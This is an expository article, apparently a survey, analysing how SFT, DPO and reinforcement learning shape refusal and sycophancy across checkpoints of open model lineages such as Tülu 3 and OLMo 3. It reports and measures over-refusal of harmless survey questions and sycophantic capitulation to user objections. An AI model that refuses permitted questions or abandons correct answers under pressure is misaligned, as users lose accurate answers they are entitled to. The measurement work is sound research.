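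The Tülu 3 safety data come from three sources. WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix contain direct harmful requests, jailbreaks and harmless prompts. CoCoNot also covers requests that a model should not simply go along with for reasons other than harm, such as questions that are incomplete or treat the model as a person. It includes contrastive prompts too, which the model should answer even though they look like requests to decline. Lambert and colleagues found that such prompts helped keep the model from over-refusing, so a developer can use the same SFT stage to teach refusal and to limit it.

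To measure what the safety data contribute, the team repeated the 8B SFT run without them. The safety average fell from 93.1 to 74.7, while most other scores stayed roughly the same. Removing WildChat instead, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, raised the safety average to 95.2. Ordinary chat data may slightly weaken refusal, though a 2-point difference from a single run is weak evidence.

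The average of 74.7 is more surprising than the fall. A model that refused nothing would score zero on the four tests that count only refusals, and at most 26 on the average. Even with perfect scores on XSTest and WildJailbreak, the 8B model trained without dedicated safety data would need to average about 62% on the other four tests to reach 74.7, so it still refused most of the harmful requests in those tests.

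Those refusals could have come from the rest of the SFT data. Much of it consists of responses by GPT-4o and other assistants that themselves decline requests, and a few refusals among ordinary answers might be enough to teach a model to refuse. The refusals could also have come from the Llama base model. The Tülu 3 tables start with the SFT checkpoint, so they cannot separate these two sources.

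Other SFT models show how much depends on the examples. Lambert and colleagues compared their 8B SFT checkpoint with three models that other recipes had produced by SFT alone, all from Llama 3.0 or 3.1 base models. The safety averages were:

| SFT-only model, 8B | Safety average |
|---|---|
| RLHFlow SFT V2 | 43.5 |
| MAmmoTH2 | 47.8 |
| Tülu 2 | 70.7 |
| Tülu 3, without its safety data | 74.7 |
| Tülu 3 | 93.1 |

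All five went through SFT with the same objective, yet their scores span almost 50 points. Training settings and base model versions differ slightly, but the data are the most likely reason for the gap.

### From the base model to SFT

The Tülu 3 scores omit the step from the base model to SFT, which matters most for the claim that refusal arises at SFT. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) covers that step for OLMo 2 1B. Labunets tested 60 harmful AdvBench prompts on the base model and the four checkpoints after it (SFT, DPO, the intermediate round of RLVR and the final Instruct model). The base model refused few of the prompts, and every later checkpoint refused nearly all of them. Labunets warns that the checkpoints differ in objective, data and optimization history, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of any one stage.

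His result shows where in the lineage the change occurs, but it reveals little about the later stages. The SFT checkpoint already refuses nearly everything, so DPO and RLVR have almost no room to add refusals. The sample is also too small to detect a modest loss. A model that refuses 95% of such prompts would still refuse all 60 about one time in twenty. A decline like the one the Tülu 3 team measured after DPO could easily go unnoticed, especially because AdvBench prompts are blunt. The comparison also includes only harmful prompts, so it cannot show whether the SFT checkpoint also refuses harmless requests more often.

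SFT may not create refusal from nothing. *Base LLMs Refuse Too*, a 2024 post by Connor Kissane and co-authors, reports that several pretrained models declined some harmful requests, though less often than their chat versions did. Those models are now old, and a base model's refusal rate depends on the prompt format, but the post shows that a model can refuse before SFT. Web pages full of chatbot transcripts contain many refusals, and a model pretrained on them can produce one when a prompt looks like the start of such a transcript. On that view, SFT makes an existing response far more probable and ties it to the assistant's turn. The low refusal rate that Labunets found in a 1B base model does not contradict this, because base models differ in size and pretraining text.

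The claim that refusal arises at SFT fits the evidence for Ai2's lineages. OLMo 2 1B goes from few refusals in the base model to nearly universal refusal after SFT, and Tülu 3 has its highest safety scores right after SFT. The claim is much weaker for SFT in general, because Ai2 put more than 100,000 safety prompts into the Tülu 3 SFT data, and OLMo 2 uses the Tülu 3 recipe. If a developer moved those examples into the preference data, much of the refusal behavior would presumably appear at DPO instead.

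In the ablation, removing the safety examples lowered the refusal rate by 18 points, but most refusals remained, so data placement explains only part of the behavior. A more informative test would remove the safety data from SFT but keep them in DPO, then measure both kinds of refusal after each stage. The OLMo 3 RL-Zero models, which had neither SFT nor safety data, allow an easier check. If they refuse harmful requests no more often than the base model, that would suggest that refusal needs examples to copy or compare. If they refuse much more often, neither SFT nor safety data would be necessary for refusal.

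### Refusals of survey questions after DPO

The studies so far mostly concern harmful requests. Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026) measured refusals of questions that people routinely answer in opinion surveys in *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*. They took 864 questions from the World Values Survey and the Arab Opinion Index and had 26 models answer them for 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. Of these, 29 cover subjects that safety training often targets, such as homosexuality, domestic violence, gender equality and religious tolerance. One is whether university is more important for a boy than for a girl. Each question has a known national average, so the researchers could check how close a model's answer came to it.

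The table gives the results for OLMo 3 32B on the 29 sensitive questions when the model was told to imagine it was a citizen of the country. Accuracy is 1 minus the distance between the model's answer and the national average, with the distance measured as a fraction of the answer scale's range. On a scale from 1 to 4, an answer of 2 scores 0.67 if the national average is 3.

| OLMo 3 32B checkpoint | Refused | Accuracy of the answers given |
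|---|---|---|
| Base | 20.5% | 0.477 |
| SFT | 9.3% | 0.599 |
| DPO | 18.6% | 0.670 |
| Final (after RL) | 35.7% | 0.667 |

Between SFT and the final model, the refusal rate almost quadruples, while the model's answers become slightly more accurate when it does respond. Zahraei and colleagues conclude that the later stages keep the model from stating what it knows but do not erase the knowledge. The refusal rate rises by 9.3 percentage points at DPO and 17.1 during reinforcement learning, although the two increases are close in log-odds, at 0.80 and 0.89. OLMo 3's reinforcement-learning data have no safety category, so refusals of harmless questions can increase at a stage that contains no safety examples. One possible cause is the general-chat part of that stage, where a language model scores replies for quality and may favor cautious ones to questions about religion or sexuality.

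The study counts any reply without a usable answer as a refusal, and base models often wander off the question, so the base model's 20.5% should not count as evidence of refusal in the usual sense. Zahraei and colleagues point out that several base and SFT checkpoints have high non-answer rates on sensitive questions but no comparable gap between sensitive and benign questions. This gap, which the study calls the safety tax, is a better measure of over-refusal. For the final OLMo 3 model it was 25.3 points at 32B and 9.8 at 7B, so the same sequence of stages can have different effects at different sizes.

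The refusal labels are also noisy. A small language model assigned them, and three people who reviewed 500 of the replies it had labeled refusals found that 27% contained an answer, often after a long disclaimer. Most of the errors were in replies from two models outside the lineages discussed here, and the safety tax of the 32B DPO and final checkpoints grew slightly after correction. The larger uncertainty comes from having only 29 questions.

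Zahraei and colleagues trace these refusals in Tülu 3 to DPO. They report that the safety tax rises from SFT to DPO to the final model in both the OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 families, with the later Tülu 3.1 release as the final Tülu model. They also examined the 8B model with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents a model's internal activity as a short list of active features. One feature was active on 28.6% of the sensitive questions, fewer than 0.4% of the moderate ones and none of the benign ones. Switching it off shifted the model's predicted answer on sensitive questions by about 0.29 scale points and left benign questions unchanged. The shift was as large in the DPO checkpoint as in the final one, so the feature was in place before reinforcement learning.

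The comparison covers only the DPO and final checkpoints, which is not enough to support this conclusion. The feature could have appeared during SFT and passed through DPO unchanged. The same study's example refusals include one by the Tülu 3 SFT checkpoint, to a question about whether it is a problem if a wife earns more than her husband. Some of these refusals therefore predate DPO, even if DPO made them more common.

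The feature's link to refusal is also indirect. Zahraei and colleagues measured how switching it off changed a predicted survey answer, read from a middle layer, rather than how often the model declined, so they describe the result as a candidate correlate. They repeated the experiment with 30 separately trained autoencoders for each checkpoint. The shift was positive in 19 for the DPO checkpoint and 16 for the final one, so the average depends on only about half of the runs. A similar search in OLMo 3 and Llama 3.1 found no feature nearly as selective.

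The behavioral finding is better supported than the mechanism. In these lineages, refusals of harmless survey questions become more frequent after SFT, whereas Tülu 3's average on the standard safety tests falls at DPO. Both can be true because a model can become more willing to answer harmful requests and less willing to answer sensitive but harmless ones during the same stage.

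## Sycophancy, stage by stage

Sycophancy is the tendency of an assistant to tell users what they want to hear, even when it is wrong. Two widely cited papers give different accounts of where it comes from. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found it in five leading assistants and traced it to preference data. In a public Anthropic dataset of human choices between pairs of responses, agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which response people chose. Both the human raters and the models trained to predict their choices sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic response to a correct one. If this account is right, sycophancy should increase during preference training.

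*Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022) found that large pretrained models tend to agree with an opinion stated in the prompt. It also found that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model against a reward learned from human choices, neither increased nor removed this tendency. In 2023 the blogger nostalgebraist reran one of the paper's tests on OpenAI's models and found little or no agreement in the base models. Only the later instruction-tuned models clearly sided with the user. Yao and colleagues review the dispute and argue that the two sides measured different behaviors.

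### Deference and capitulation

Deference means moving toward a claim or opinion the user has stated. For example, a user writes, "I think the capital of Australia is Sydney. What is it?" and a model that would otherwise answer Canberra answers Sydney. Capitulation means abandoning an answer when the user objects. For example, the model answers Canberra, the user replies, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right," and the model switches to Sydney.

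A model could plausibly learn deference from web text alone, because a claim early in a document often predicts what follows. To learn capitulation, it would need conversations in which one party backs down, and these are probably rarer on the web than in the data that developers prepare for assistants. Three series of measurements from 2026 let us check this guess against successive checkpoints.

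### Three benchmarks on three lineages

Yang and colleagues ran three benchmarks on every checkpoint of SmolLM3 3B, Tülu 3 8B and the Instruct route of OLMo 3 7B.

SycEval tests whether rebuttals can move a model from a correct answer to a wrong one, using 500 grade-school math problems and 500 medical questions. For each question the model answers correctly, another language model generates a wrong answer and rebuttals supporting it. The rebuttals come in four strengths, from a plain contradiction to a fabricated citation. The model receives each rebuttal twice, once after its answer to test capitulation and once in a fresh conversation before the question to test deference. The score is the share of these exchanges that end in a wrong answer.

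The opinion test uses items by Perez and co-authors. In each one, a user describes their background and views on philosophy, politics or language research, then asks which of two positions the model supports. A model that ignores the user's views would side with the user about half the time, so 50% is neutral.

ELEPHANT uses a judge model to mark whether a reply to someone seeking advice validates the user emotionally, avoids direct guidance, or accepts the user's framing of the situation. The summary score in the table averages four such rates.

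| Benchmark | Lineage | Base | SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinion test | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinion test | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinion test | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
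| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Scores rose in four cases at preference training, by an average of 4.2 points. OLMo 3 accounts for three of them, one on each benchmark, and Tülu 3 for the fourth, on the opinion test. SmolLM3's score did not rise on any benchmark. Its preference data derive from the Tülu 3 mixture, and the two lineages' SycEval scores fell by nearly the same amount at this stage (5.4 and 5.8 points), although one used APO and the other DPO. This suggests that the preference data matter more than the choice between these two objectives, but two lineages are weak evidence.

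The count of four also depends on which ELEPHANT rates are averaged. Yang and colleagues measured seven and averaged four. One they left out is the rate of indirect replies to forum posters who asked whether they had behaved badly and whom the forum had judged to be at fault. That rate rose at DPO by 15.7 points in Tülu 3 and 18.1 in OLMo 3. Averaging all seven rates turns Tülu 3's drop of 0.8 points into a rise of about 1.5 and cuts OLMo 3's rise from 4.0 to about 1.2, which would make the count five of nine. A change of one or two points is too small to support a strong claim. It is safer to conclude that preference training changed social sycophancy little on average but made replies less direct in this one setting.

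SycEval also tests the reverse case, in which the model starts with a wrong answer and should give way when the user argues for the right one. At the DPO stage, Tülu 3 gave up fewer correct answers (50.9% to 45.1%) and accepted more corrections (70.0% to 78.5%), so it became better at telling good objections from bad ones. OLMo 3 gave up slightly more correct answers and accepted fewer corrections (76.4% to 71.2%). A score that counted only changed answers would not show this difference.

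### Changes in the mix of questions

SycEval's pooled score hides large differences between its two question sets. The OLMo 3 SFT checkpoint abandoned 46.9% of its correct mathematics answers and 86.7% of its correct medical ones. At DPO, the mathematics rate rose to 53.5%, the medical rate fell to 82.2%, and the pooled score rose by 3.3 points. Tülu 3's rates fell on both sets, from 27.6% to 23.0% in mathematics and from 79.6% to 69.9% in medicine, so the finding that DPO reduced its sycophancy holds however the two sets are weighted.

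The direction of the change from the base model to SFT depends on the mix of questions. A model faces rebuttals on the questions it first answers correctly, and post-training changes the mix of those questions. The Llama 3.1 base model, from which Tülu 3 starts, abandoned 54.6% of its correct mathematics answers and 61.2% of its correct medical answers. Its pooled rate of 59.0% implies that about a third of its exchanges concerned mathematics. After SFT, mathematics' share was about 55%, because the model solved more of the mathematics problems. The pooled rate fell to 50.9%, but with the base model's mix of questions it would have risen to about 62%, because SFT made Tülu 3 much less likely to abandon correct answers in mathematics and much more likely to abandon them in medicine.

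Base models also received a different prompt, a transcript ending in "Revised Answer:", which implies that the answer should change. The later checkpoints received the rebuttal as an ordinary user message, without that label. The label probably explains some of the base models' high rates on SycEval.

### The level after SFT and the rise during it

Yang and colleagues summarize their results by dividing the SFT checkpoint's score by the score of a later checkpoint. In every row of the table, the SFT score is at least 92% of the score after preference training and at least 85% of the final score. They conclude that pretraining and SFT establish most sycophancy and that preference training is secondary.

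On the opinion test, OLMo 3 goes from 71.6 in the base model to 79.6 after SFT, 81.8 after DPO and 93.5 after reinforcement learning. The SFT score is 85% of the final score, but that ratio includes agreement already present in the base model. By the same calculation, pretraining would account for 77% of the final score, even though a neutral model would score 50. The increase at each stage is a better measure of its contribution. Of the 21.9 points added in post-training, SFT accounts for 8.0 (37%), DPO for 2.2 (10%) and reinforcement learning for 11.7 (53%). In log-odds, which correct for the shrinking room for increase near 100%, reinforcement learning's share is about 67%.

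The same calculation for all three lineages shows that they have little in common. The last column is reinforcement learning for OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, and for SmolLM3 it is the final merge of the APO checkpoint with a model trained on long contexts.

| Opinion test, change in points | Mid-training | SFT | Preference training | Last step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | +24.7 | −4.3 | 0.0 | −0.1 | +20.3 |
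| OLMo 3 7B | in the base model | +8.0 | +2.2 | +11.7 | +21.9 |
| Tülu 3 8B | no separate checkpoint | +12.7 | +7.2 | +1.5 | +21.4 |

All three base models score near 72 and all three final models score between 91.7 and 93.5, but the largest rise comes at mid-training in SmolLM3, at SFT in Tülu 3 and at reinforcement learning in OLMo 3. The OLMo 3 figure for SFT covers two rounds, because Instruct SFT starts from the Think SFT checkpoint. Preference training is not the largest contributor in any lineage, which supports part of Yang and colleagues' conclusion. Their other claim, that sycophancy is largely in place by the end of SFT, holds for two of the three lineages on this test.

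Reinforcement learning probably affects OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 differently because the rewards differ. Programs check every reply in Tülu 3, but a language model scores the general chat in the OLMo 3 mixture, and it might score replies higher when they side with the user. The ELEPHANT results count somewhat against this explanation. OLMo 3's score fell by 1.1 points at the same stage, and a judge that rewards agreement might be expected to reward emotional validation too. Running the opinion test on Ai2's RL-Zero models for general chat and for instruction following would be an easy way to check whether the judge's rewards raise agreement.

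Yang and colleagues' claim is strongest for ELEPHANT. SFT accounts for about 91% of OLMo 3's rise there and slightly more than all of it in the other two lineages, whose scores later fell a little. The size of the rise is less certain. In OLMo 3, the share of advice replies that validate the user emotionally went from 26.4% in the base model to 83.9% after SFT, but only 36% of the base model's replies passed a coherence filter. Among those, 47.1% validated the user, which reduces the rise from 57 points to 37. By the same judge's ratings, 19.3% of human-written replies to the same questions validated the user.

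Forced choices work even worse for base models. When Yang and colleagues asked for a one-word verdict on posters the forum had judged at fault, the OLMo 3 base model sided with the poster in 99.7% of cases and the SmolLM3 base model in 0.2%. Each model gave almost every post the same label, so comparing it with a later checkpoint would measure the loss of a preference for one label.

### An objection that names no alternative

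*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tests only capitulation. A model answers a multiple-choice question from MMLU, a set of exam questions on 57 subjects, and the user then objects. The 11 objections range from "Are you sure?" to "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake." None includes an alternative answer. The score is the share of correct answers that the model replaces with a wrong one.

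In OLMo 3 7B the rate was 12.5% after SFT, 31.6% after DPO and 33.0% after reinforcement learning. The 95% intervals extend less than one point in each direction, so the choice of questions cannot explain the 19-point rise after DPO. Blank and colleagues conclude that capitulation emerges in DPO, and they then retrained that stage with other data and objectives. By comparison, the largest change in Yang and colleagues' summary scores at preference training was 7.2 points.

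Blank and colleagues also tested every checkpoint on the same 1,000 questions, drawn from those that all 49 models in their study answered correctly. This filter selects easy questions. Only 1,032 of the 14,042 MMLU test questions qualified, partly because the weakest model scored just 28%. The largest subjects in the final set are miscellaneous facts and high-school psychology. Models should hold easy answers more firmly than difficult ones, so capitulation may well be more common on harder questions.

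The reply format also leaves the model little room to explain why its first answer was right. A system prompt tells it to give only the answer, and the second reply is limited to ten tokens. Several of the objections tell the model to correct itself, and the simplest way to comply in that space is to pick another letter. The test is therefore good at detecting whether a model obeys an instruction to change its answer. It shows less about how often users would get a wrong answer in an ordinary conversation, where the model could explain itself.

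Blank and colleagues ran six further prompts that do name a wrong option, such as "But isn't the answer B?" The table lists these separately from the prompts that don't.

| Share of correct answers abandoned | No alternative named | Wrong option named |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B, SFT | 12.5% | 97.5% |
| OLMo 3 7B, DPO | 31.6% | 96.7% |
| OLMo 3 7B, final | 33.0% | 94.5% |
| Tülu 3 8B, SFT | 11.4% | 71.4% |
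| Tülu 3 8B, DPO | 7.0% | 61.2% |
| Tülu 3 8B, final | 5.3% | 65.7% |

They argue that the extra prompts do not affect their findings, because the ranking of the models stays mostly the same. However, the difference between the OLMo 3 SFT and DPO checkpoints does depend on the prompt. The SFT checkpoint looks fairly robust when the user merely doubts its answer, but it gives way almost every time when the user suggests a wrong alternative, and DPO does not raise that rate. The claim that "capitulation emerges at DPO" is therefore accurate for bare objections in this lineage and wrong for objections with an alternative.

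This series includes no base models, so it cannot show how much of the 97.5% came from SFT and how much from the base model. Huang and Cai's study of 741 checkpoints suggests that some of it predates post-training, because a related measure rose during OLMo 3's mid-training.

### How far a claim moves an answer

All the scores so far count changed answers, which depend on both how strongly the user influences the model and how strongly the model prefers its own answer. Yao and colleagues measured the two separately in 13 checkpoints: OLMo 2 7B at four stages, Tülu 3 8B at three, and the base and Instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B.

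They presented each multiple-choice question twice, once alone and once after a sentence that named one option, and read the probabilities of the answer letters. The gap is the lead of the model's own answer $\hat{a}$ over the named option $x$ in log-probability. The push is the part of that lead that the sentence removes:

$$\text{gap} = \log p(\hat{a}) - \log p(x), \qquad \text{push} = \text{gap}_{\text{alone}} - \text{gap}_{\text{with claim}}$$

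The model flips when it switches its answer to the named option. This requires a push at least as large as the original gap, which is the model's firmness on the question.

Suppose the correct answer is C and the user writes, "I think the answer is B." The invented numbers below are for a base model and its post-trained version.

| Invented numbers | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
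| Probability of C and of B, question alone | 60% and 20% | 95% and 1% |
| Gap, question alone (firmness) | 1.10 | 4.55 |
| Probability of C and of B, with the claim | 36% and 48% | 80% and 15% |
| Gap, with the claim | −0.29 | 1.67 |
| Push | 1.39 | 2.88 |
| Flip | yes | no |

The claim moved the post-trained model twice as far as the base model, but only the base model changed its answer. Post-training therefore made the model more sycophantic as measured by the size of the shift, but less sycophantic as measured by changed answers.

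Real models show a similar pattern. Their typical lead grew two- to twentyfold in post-training, while accuracy on most of the datasets moved by only a few points. Within one checkpoint, the push from "I think the answer is B" differed by at most a factor of two or three between loosely and firmly held answers, but the lead differed several-fold, so most of the difference in flip rates comes from the lead. To compare checkpoints fairly, Yao and colleagues sorted each model's correctly answered questions into fifths by lead and plotted each fifth at its typical lead, which let them compare two models at equal leads.

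This pattern also holds for larger models. Base models' leads stayed between 2 and 5 logits from 7B to 72B, and the 70B Llama 3.1 base model was less firm than the 8B Instruct model (3.5 against 5.0 logits in the plain format). A user's claim shifted large models about as much as small ones.

A user's claim that an answer is correct raises that answer's probability partly just by mentioning it. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" does not indicate which option is correct, but it still raises the probability of B. This effect was between 50% and 100% as large as the effect of a professor's claim. Yao and colleagues subtract it before attributing anything to deference. In the base models, a claim by the user or a professor had an effect about one logit larger than a mention, while a claim by a stranger who is almost always wrong had no more effect than a mention.

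This effect was small, but its order was consistent. Yao and colleagues chose ten comparisons between kinds of claim, such as a professor's statement against an unreliable stranger's, and checked whether each came out the same way in a base model and its released descendant. Across five pairs of models and four datasets, 196 of 200 did. They conclude that deference comes from pretraining. The evidence supports this well for the order of the sources, but less well for the strength of the effect. Post-training raised the weight of the user and the professor to between two and four logits above a mention in OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, while models from the Llama 3.1 base stayed at about the base's level. Much of the final model's deference in the first three lineages therefore arose after pretraining.

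### What happens when the user objects

The same 13 checkpoints also received a follow-up message after answering. When the message was only "Are you sure? I don't think that's right," the three base models that Yao and colleagues could test abandoned at most 20% of their correct answers at almost every level of firmness, and close to none of the firmest fifth. The released models abandoned more than half of their low-firmness answers, and Llama 3.1 Instruct abandoned nearly all of them. Among the firmest fifth, the released models abandoned between 6% and 52%, depending on the model. Every post-trained checkpoint abandoned more answers than its base model at the same firmness, so changed confidence does not explain the difference.

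Sycophancy is already present in the SFT checkpoints. In Tülu 3, the SFT checkpoint gave in more often than any later one at every level of firmness, and DPO reduced the rate. In OLMo 2, the rate rose at SFT, again at DPO, and again at the last stage.

"I think the answer is B" had a much stronger effect as a reply to the model's answer than before the question. It flipped between 61% and 100% of the post-trained models' correct answers as a reply, compared with 12% to 52% before the question. Most of the models were barely less likely to give up answers they held firmly. OLMo 2 gave up all of its firmest answers at every stage, and Tülu 3 gave up between a third and three quarters of them, depending on the stage. Yao and colleagues call this compliance, since an update based on evidence should be smaller when the model was surer to begin with. Qwen2.5 Instruct came closest to that pattern,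 following the user on nearly all of its loosely held answers but only about a quarter of its firmest.

The origin of capitulation is less clear when an objection names an alternative answer than when it is bare. With a named alternative, the Llama 3.1 base model already gave up about half of its answers, however firmly it held them, while the Mistral base model kept its firm ones. The claim that post-training installs capitulation is therefore secure for bare objections but depends on the model lineage for named alternatives. However, base models also gave way to bare objections on one dataset, which had only two options per question. Yao and colleagues also mention a 2026 study by Genadi and co-authors in which base models with three to four billion parameters gave up answers about half the time under a bare challenge.

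All of these results are based on one letter per reply. Yao and colleagues found that the models nearly always wrote the letter with the highest probability, but a model that reasons at length before answering might behave differently.

### Where the three series agree

All three series include the SFT and DPO checkpoints of Tülu 3 8B. Two also include those of OLMo 3 7B, while Yao and colleagues used OLMo 2.

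| Test | Tülu 3, SFT → DPO | OLMo lineage, SFT → DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, rebuttals with a wrong answer | 50.9% → 45.1% | OLMo 3: 60.5% → 63.8% |
| Blank and colleagues, no alternative named | 11.4% → 7.0% | OLMo 3: 12.5% → 31.6% |
| Blank and colleagues, wrong option named | 71.4% → 61.2% | OLMo 3: 97.5% → 96.7% |
| Yao and colleagues, bare objection | falls at every level of firmness | OLMo 2: rises |

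DPO lowered capitulation in Tülu 3 on every measure in the table. Test design cannot explain the drop, because it appears with both bare objections and named alternatives, in mathematics, medicine and general knowledge, and with scores from both a judge model and letter probabilities. However, all the measures test the same training run, and a rerun of the DPO stage could in principle give a different result. A possible cause of the drop is that GPT-4o rated the candidate responses partly on honesty and truthfulness, and responses that stick to correct facts would score well on both.

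For OLMo 3, capitulation rises in both series, by 3.3 points in one and 19.1 in the other. Differences in the prompts probably explain most of the gap. Every rebuttal in SycEval names a wrong answer, and Blank and colleagues found no rise at DPO with prompts of that kind. They saw the large increase only with bare objections, which SycEval does not include.

The questions differ too. Blank and colleagues used easy facts that all their models knew. SycEval uses mathematics problems, on which a model can write out and recheck a solution, and medical questions, on which the OLMo 3 checkpoints gave in more than 80% of the time. The small rise in the pooled SycEval score comes entirely from mathematics.

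The two evaluations also score replies differently. SycEval pools rebuttals given before the question with those given after the answer, so a change that affects only capitulation appears about half as large. Its judge reads a full answer, whereas Blank and colleagues read a single letter and leave out replies without one. Such replies made up 1.8% of OLMo 3's second turns after SFT and 6.1% after DPO, too few to matter much. Running the 11 bare objections on the SycEval questions would show how much of the gap comes from the prompts alone.

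The two series largely agree about base models when an objection names an alternative answer. The Llama 3.1 base model abandoned 59% of its answers to such objections in one series and about half in the other. The overall results seem to conflict, because the base model has the highest SycEval rate in each lineage that Yang and colleagues tested, while Yao and colleagues report that base models mostly keep their answers. But only Yao and colleagues tested bare objections, to which base models respond much less.

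### Which claims the measures support

A flip or capitulation rate is the right measure of how often a released model will replace a correct answer with a wrong one. It does not show whether a training stage made the model more open to influence, because firmness can hide that change. Comparing the push at equal firmness supports claims about openness to influence, but so far only Yao and colleagues have measured it from stage to stage. This measurement requires access to the model's probabilities and questions with a fixed set of options, so it can't be used for open-ended advice of the kind that ELEPHANT scores.

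The opinion test is the most relevant to the dispute between the two early papers because it reuses the items of Perez and co-authors. All three base models in the study by Yang and colleagues sided with the user about 72% of the time, above the neutral 50%, which supports the view that pretraining accounts for part of the behavior. Post-training then added about 20 points in every lineage, so the early finding that training on human feedback added nothing does not extend to these later recipes. On the items about language research, where OpenAI's base models had shown little or no sycophancy, the three base models sided with the user 67% to 78% of the time. The blogger's negative result may therefore be specific to OpenAI's models or to how they were prompted.

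None of the three series directly tests the claim by Sharma and co-authors, which concerns preferences that people expressed. The preferences in these series come almost entirely from the judgments of GPT models or from pairing a stronger model's outputs with a weaker one's. Yang and colleagues' title, *Don't Blame The Preferences*, is thus broader than their evidence. Human preferences could have a large effect on sycophancy even if these data have little.

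A fair test needs a lineage with a public SFT checkpoint and a last stage trained on human choices. Two lineages in *Coopshift*, InternLM2 and Nemotron-Cascade, are candidates. Running the opinion test and a bare-objection test on their SFT and final checkpoints would show whether sycophancy rises at that stage. Retraining from the same SFT checkpoint on model-judged pairs would then show whether the human choices caused any rise.

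## Length, style and variety of answers, stage by stage

Reply length is the simplest behavior to compare across checkpoints. Researchers can send every checkpoint the same prompts and count the tokens in each reply, without a judge model or answer key. But base models often run on until they hit the token limit, so a difference in length between the base model and the SFT checkpoint means little. For models that write out their reasoning, the reasoning and the answer need separate counts.

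### Longer answers after preference training

The early evidence comes from Tülu 3's predecessor, Tülu 2, which Ai2 released in SFT and DPO versions. Comparisons from 2024 found that answers were longer after DPO, by 40–45% in one replication.

OLMo 3 also became wordier after preference training, but Ai2 took steps to limit this, such as capping the length gap in chat pairs at 100 tokens. The published Instruct SFT and DPO checkpoints therefore reflect only the increase, if any, that remained after these corrections, and are a poor guide to what the original data would have done.

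DPO can lengthen answers by much more than the gap between chosen and rejected responses. Suppose that a model ends its answer after each sentence with probability $h$. Its answers then average $1/h$ sentences, or 10 if $h$ is 0.1. An answer of $n$ sentences contains $n-1$ decisions to continue and one decision to stop. If training changes $h$ to $h'$, the decision to stop adds the same amount to the implicit rewards of both responses in a pair and cancels out. The difference that DPO tries to increase is then

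$$r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r) = \beta\,(n_c - n_r)\,\log\frac{1-h'}{1-h}$$

where $n_c$ and $n_r$ are the lengths of the chosen and rejected responses. When the chosen response is longer, lowering $h'$ always reduces the loss, even after the model's answers have become longer than the chosen ones. SFT on the chosen responses has a natural stopping point, because its loss is lowest when the model's average length matches theirs.

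Pairs in which the rejected response is longer push the other way. In an invented dataset, the two responses always differ by five sentences and the chosen one is longer in 55% of pairs, so on average it is longer by only half a sentence. With a $\beta$ of 0.5 and a starting $h$ of 0.1, the loss is lowest when $h'$ is about 0.025, which means answers averaging about 40 sentences. If the responses in the data average 10 sentences, SFT on the chosen ones would leave the model's average near 10.

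Real training stops well short of this point because the learning rate is small and the responses differ in many ways besides length. At the start of the stage, the pressure toward longer answers is proportional to the average length gap. OLMo 3's cap therefore removes the pairs that contribute most to this pressure, but the remaining pairs still favor longer answers if their chosen responses are longer on average.

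Judges that favor long answers add to the effect. In Tülu 3, GPT-4o's ratings determined which response became the chosen one, so any bias toward length in those ratings carried over into the preference pairs. In OLMo 3, a judge model also scores general chat during reinforcement learning. If it gives four sampled answers 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, from shortest to longest, the trainer subtracts the mean, leaving the shortest with −0.15 and the longest with +0.15. Training on these values makes longer answers more probable.

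The same bias can make longer answers score higher in evaluation. Karouzos and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini compare each OLMo 3 checkpoint with the base model on Alpaca, a set of open-ended instructions. On the Think route, the win rate was 84.3% after SFT, 95.2% after DPO and 83.9% after reinforcement learning. On the Instruct route, it was 48.7%, 73.9% and 66.3%. Both routes peak at DPO, and if the answers are also longest there, part of the peak may reflect length. AlpacaEval's maintainers added a length-controlled win rate in 2024 for this reason.

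Length also distinguishes one assistant from another. Qiu and colleagues compared 18 released models and found that two answers to the same question differed in length by 486 characters on average when they came from the same model, and by 1,511 when they came from different models. The similarity of two answers' embeddings (numerical representations used to compare meaning) had a correlation of only 0.075 with their similarity in length. A checkpoint can therefore become much wordier without any visible change in an embedding-based measure of variety.

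### The branching factor

The branching factor measures variety from the model's probabilities instead of comparing finished answers. At each position $t$ the model's probabilities for the next token have an entropy $H_t = -\sum_v p_t(v)\log p_t(v)$, where $v$ runs over the possible tokens. The branching factor is the exponential of the average entropy over an answer of $T$ tokens:

$$\text{BF} = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H_t\Big)$$

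The branching factor can be read as the effective number of candidate tokens at each step. If two tokens are always equally likely, it is 2. If one has a probability of 90% and the other 10%, it is about 1.4.

Yang's (2026) doctoral dissertation, *Beyond Surface Alignment*, uses the branching factor to study how post-training narrows what a model can write. The branching factor falls as an answer gets longer in both the base and Instruct versions of Llama 3 70B. A training stage that lengthens answers can therefore lower the average branching factor even if the model is no more predictable at any given position. Comparing checkpoints at equal lengths avoids this problem, and Yang did so in one comparison, between reasoning models and assistants that answer directly.

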